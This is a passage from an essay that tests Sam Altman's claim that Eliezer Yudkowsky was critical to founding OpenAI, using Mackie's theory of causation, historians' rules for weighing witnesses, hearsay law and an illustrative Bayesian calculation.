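Even if Altman was sincere in 2023 and remembered correctly, his post doesn't show that OpenAI would not exist without Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky could have helped bring it about without being indispensable, or merely brought its founding forward by a year or two. A founder may have some idea, however imperfect, of who influenced him, but he can't observe what would have happened without that influence.

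### What "cause" can mean

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, began with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. They mean that the short circuit and some other conditions were together enough to start a fire, and that the other conditions would not have started one alone. They don't mean that the short circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have burned the house too, or that it was sufficient, since little would have burned if the house had had a good sprinkler.

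Let A be the short circuit, X the conditions that had to accompany it, and Y every other combination that would burn the house down. The house burns if and only if

(A and X) or Y.

Mackie called this kind of contributing cause an "inus condition", an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Someone who says that one thing caused a fire implies that the other conditions it needed were present and that no other set of conditions sufficient for a fire was, but need not be able to list any of them. People know that sweets rot teeth without knowing everything else that has to go wrong. Similarly, Altman could have good reason to think that Yudkowsky helped lead him to AGI without knowing what else it took.

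A necessary cause has to be part of every combination of conditions that produces the effect. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus. It isn't sufficient, because some people are immune, but nobody gets yellow fever without it. To show that Yudkowsky was necessary to OpenAI in this sense, a historian would have to consider every way the lab could have come about and show that he played a part in each.

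*Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* summarises Mackie's later, simpler account of what people ordinarily mean by a cause. A cause is "necessary in the circumstances", meaning that the effect would not have happened without it if everything else had been the same. The most natural reading of Altman's phrase "critical in the decision to start openai" is therefore that the same people, with the same fears in 2015, would have decided otherwise without Yudkowsky. On this reading, Altman was claiming more than that Yudkowsky helped, but not that nobody could have founded such a lab without him.

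Mackie also discussed two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent other men if they had refused the job. Smith and Jones still caused the crime, although it would have happened without them. Yudkowsky may be in a similar position. If somebody else would have persuaded Altman by 2017, Yudkowsky still influenced him, but changed only the date when OpenAI began.

| Statement | Kind of causal claim |
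|---|---|
| Altman: Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" | Contributing cause of an interest |
| Altman: he "helped deepmind get funded" | Contributing cause of an investment |
| Altman: he was "critical in the decision to start openai" | Necessary in the circumstances |
| Altman: he did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI | Largest effect on timing |
| Musk: OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist | Necessary in the circumstances |
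| Legg: Kurzweil's book gave him his forecast | Contributing cause of a belief |
| Hassabis: he would have worked on AGI even if the company had failed | Denies that the company was necessary to his work |
| Amodei: Joy's essay had a profound impact on him | Contributing cause of a worry, with no claim about a lab |

### More than anyone else

Anyone who talks of "accelerating" AGI is talking about timing. Let D(*p*) be the delay if person *p* had never worked on AI or written about it:

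D(*p*) = date of AGI without *p* − date of AGI with *p*.

In Altman's opinion, Yudkowsky has done more to accelerate AGI than any researcher, investor or chip designer. But nobody knows how much even one person has accelerated it.

These delays also overlap. If DeepMind needed both Hassabis's plan and Thiel's money, removing either man removes the whole lab, so each gets full credit for the same months of delay. The delays therefore can't be added up. Small changes in the guesses could also change a ranking based on them.

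Altman's opinion is more reasonable than it sounds if we consider what Mackie called the "causal field", the background against which someone looks for a cause. If a man asks why he has developed skin cancer when he didn't have it before, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If he asks why he has it when other men who received the same dose do not, the answer must be something else. Likewise, faster chips and better neural networks must be part of the answer to why AI advances faster now than in 1995, but they don't explain why a few people set out to build AGI when others with the same chips and money thought the idea silly. Altman probably had something like this second question in mind, since he mentioned how far outside respectable opinion AGI had been. Yudkowsky's influence is a serious candidate for the answer, though so is that of Kurzweil, whom both Legg and Amodei have credited.

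### How historians weigh a witness

In their manual for historians, *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), Langlois and Seignobos advised judging each statement separately, by asking whether its author had reason to lie and whether he was in a position to know.

They thought the most important question was when the witness wrote something down, and told historians to treat memoirs with special distrust. Altman posted his remark more than seven years after OpenAI's founding. His 2015 blog post about the danger of AI is much better evidence of what he feared. NonZero Newsletter points out that he wrote it before OpenAI's prominence gave him a reason to fake concern. But in that post he recommended Bostrom.

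A witness must also have been able to observe what he reports. Langlois and Seignobos gave the example of a subordinate who describes the secret deliberations of a council he could not have attended. Altman was present for OpenAI's founding but not for DeepMind's. Nobody could have directly observed that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else. Langlois and Seignobos classed sweeping judgments of this kind as inferences, and asked whether the author had enough information to make them.

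They also warned against trusting an air of conviction, because an actor or a habitual liar can lie with more conviction than a hesitant person shows when telling the truth. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI describes Altman's intonation and body language as very strong signals of sincerity. The researcher regrets having taken Altman's safety arguments at face value, and now believes that Altman lied about his motives.

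As for motive, Altman had safety-minded critics to win over, but thanking someone for speeding up AGI was a poor way to do it.

Langlois and Seignobos also noted that a writer may exaggerate for dramatic effect by crediting one person with what many people did. They thought historians should be more suspicious of a statement the better it is as a story. A prophet who brings about the disaster he warned of makes an excellent story, which is a reason to doubt that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else", but hardly a reason to doubt that he helped DeepMind get funded.

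### Is it a statement against interest?

People tend to believe a speaker who praises his critic, because he seems to gain nothing by it. American courts apply a similar idea to hearsay. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a court to hear an absent witness's statement if it was so damaging to his money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. Altman's post did him no damage of that kind. New Jersey's rule also counts damage to "social interest", which comes closer to Altman's case. He did admit that the inspiration for his company was partly someone else's, and he gave the public a reason to listen to a man who says the company may kill them. But the harm to him from this was small.

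The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) shows how to treat a statement that only partly hurts the speaker. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris admitted carrying it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Court held that judges must test each remark separately, because a good way to lie is to mix falsehood with truth that damages the speaker. Harris's admission that he knew about the drugs hurt him, but naming Williamson did not, and he might have hoped it would shorten his sentence. Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded everything Harris said, since he was trying to shift the main responsibility to someone else.

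Altman's post could be read in the same way. Two months after releasing ChatGPT, he named OpenAI's best-known critic as the person who had done most to speed up AGI. Readers who thought the speed was dangerous would see him as passing on the blame, while those who welcomed it would see him as generous, so he lost little with either group.

Charles IX of France said he was responsible for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572. According to Langlois and Seignobos, this was a false boast that historians later mistook for a confession. Altman's word "accelerate" may mislead people in the same way, since he could mean it as a compliment.

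Crediting someone else is still a little more believable than crediting oneself. Musk stood to gain a lot when he told the jury that OpenAI was his idea. If Amodei thanked Yudkowsky, that would be stronger evidence, because Amodei has much more to lose by it.

Hassabis has made a statement that did go against his own interest. *What just happened?* quotes him on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot whose makers trained it on human judgments of its answers. "I thought it wouldn't work," he said, before conceding that a real chatbot needed the technique. He was admitting he had been wrong about an idea that safety researchers had championed. This is good evidence that those researchers helped AI progress, but it isn't evidence of why anyone founded DeepMind.

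### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a remark should change someone's mind. For a hypothesis H and a remark R,

P(H given R) = P(R given H) × P(H) / P(R),

where P(R) is the overall chance of the remark, averaged over the cases where H is true and where it is false. The figures below are invented, and only illustrate the method.

Start with the hypothesis that Altman's interest in AGI owed something to Yudkowsky, and give it a probability of 50%. If it is true, suppose there was a 20% chance that he would ever post such a remark, since most people never publicly thank those who influenced them. If it is false, he might still have posted it to tease or flatter, so say 4%. The result is

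0.20 × 0.50 / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 83%.

Now take the hypothesis that OpenAI would not have been founded without Yudkowsky, and start it at 10%. To keep the sums simple, suppose he could have been indispensable only by influencing Altman. In that case Altman might have been very slightly readier to thank him, so say 21%. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of the remark is 11%. That figure is an average of about 20% for cases where Yudkowsky influenced Altman without being indispensable, and 4% for cases where he had no influence. The result is

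0.21 × 0.10 / (0.21 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.90) = 0.021 / 0.12 = 17.5%.

| Hypothesis | Before the remark | Chance of the remark if true | Chance of the remark if false | After the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's interest in AGI owed something to Yudkowsky | 50% | 20% | 4% | 83% |
| OpenAI would not have been founded without Yudkowsky | 10% | 21% | 11% | 17.5% |

Nearly all of the rise from 10% to 17.5% in the probability that Yudkowsky was indispensable comes from ruling out cases where he had no influence. Among cases where he did influence Altman, the share in which he was indispensable rises only from 20% to 21%, because Altman would have thanked him in much the same words whether or not the lab could have managed without him.

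Someone who thinks Altman was quite likely to tease Yudkowsky might raise the 4% to 10%. The results then fall to 67% and 14%, but the share stays at 21%.

### Ten articles repeating one remark

Many writers have quoted Altman's post since 2023, including in The Spectator. These copies don't change the odds that he was telling the truth, because the writers would have copied the post whether or not its claim was true. A reader who has seen the claim in ten places may still feel surer of it than someone who has seen it once. If that reader treated the ten articles as separate witnesses, each as informative as the original post, they would multiply the odds by 5 ten times and go from even odds to almost ten million to one.

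Langlois and Seignobos point out that a hundred copies of an observation are still one observation. Articles that repeat Altman's statement help confirm that he wrote it. An article is further evidence that the claim is true only if its writer might have learned that it was false and dropped it, for instance by interviewing someone who was at the founders' dinners. The same applies to the retellings of Hassabis's evening with Thiel.

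### The case for a small circle

The best argument for Yudkowsky's importance draws on several founders' accounts, not just Altman's. Altman and Legg have both credited him, and Amodei, Brockman and Musk had read him or writers who drew on his work. These men run or have run rival labs, and some have faced each other in court, so they have no common interest in making Yudkowsky look important. Their stories also differ in the details. Langlois and Seignobos thought that accounts which agree on only a few points prove more than accounts which match throughout, because witnesses whose accounts match have probably copied.

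But the founders are not fully independent witnesses. Langlois and Seignobos wanted witnesses from different groups, and these men shared friends, investors and sometimes an employer. Someone in Yudkowsky's circle is likely to mention him whether or not he influenced them much.

The circle may have mattered more because so few other people took AGI seriously. Altman told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune, that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014". He said people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. He was looking back about ten years later, but there is little doubt that AGI was outside the mainstream then.

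*What just happened?* makes a case that depends much less on founders' memories. Paul Christiano, who had been active on LessWrong since 2010, worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, and the company later used the method in ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, persuaded his new colleagues that they were falling behind on language models, and led the work on Sparrow. Papers and products record much of this. This is strong evidence that people worried about AI sped up its development, but weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, since he thought one of Christiano's main proposals avoided the hard part of the problem.

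### The case that it would have happened anyway

By 2015 there were other reasons to start an AI lab. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, which recognised objects in pictures more accurately than any earlier program. According to Fortune, people kept recommending him to Altman, who "stalked" him at a conference. Google, Facebook and Baidu were already competing for researchers like him, and chips were getting faster every year. Sutskever and Alec Radford later did most of the work on GPT-1, the first of the models that led to ChatGPT. Amodei, too, changed fields only once neural networks began to work.

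Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI through Thiel. But she also writes that Thiel's complaint about technological stagnation turned Altman, then running Y Combinator, towards "hard tech", including AI. Thiel could have held that view without Yudkowsky's influence.

The weak point in this case is that good results did not persuade everyone that AGI was near. *What just happened?*, written by someone who joined DeepMind in 2018, reports that in 2019 almost nobody there except Legg was sympathetic to a forecast of AGI within about six years. DeepMind paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. If specialists at the leading lab could see such results without expecting AGI soon, someone had to give people that expectation.

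People who say that somebody else would have done it also have to say who. The essay's writer expects that the ChatGPT team used this claim to justify its release, but argues that the likely rivals were also researchers who said they were motivated by safety. In Mackie's terms, Yudkowsky's readers were in Y as well as in A. If so, removing him would have closed several routes at once, which would make him more like the yellow fever virus than the short circuit. The argument fits the race of 2022 better than the founding of OpenAI, since Google and Baidu had been investing in neural networks for commercial reasons long before OpenAI was founded.

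### What no founder can report

Altman can describe how he came to OpenAI, but whether he could have come to it another way depended on managers at Google, investors he never met, and students who might have taken up AGI a few years later. His thanks to Yudkowsky are not evidence of what those people would have done. Even a perfectly honest founder with a perfect memory could say only what he believes about that.

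People also find it easy to imagine whichever alternative history suits them. *What just happened?* says researchers at the AI companies did this constantly, justifying their work by picturing how much worse things would be without it. A founder may decide that Yudkowsky made a dangerous race happen, in order to share the responsibility for it, or that the race would have happened anyway, in order to escape the responsibility altogether.

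People can disagree about how much something mattered even when the records are good. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue instead of human feedback. The essay disputes this, citing OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. That disagreement is about one technique in one product, and there are published experiments to consult. Altman's claim is harder to settle because it covers the whole field over some twenty years.

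Other kinds of evidence would help more than another founder's thanks. Internal plans at Google, Facebook and Baidu from 2010 to 2015 might show whether any of them was heading for AGI without prompting from Yudkowsky's circle. The careers of AGI researchers who had never heard of him might also help, particularly in countries where few people read LessWrong. If many such researchers were already looking for money and computing power by 2015, OpenAI or something like it was probably coming. If there were hardly any, Altman's compliment may have been close to the truth, though he couldn't have known that.
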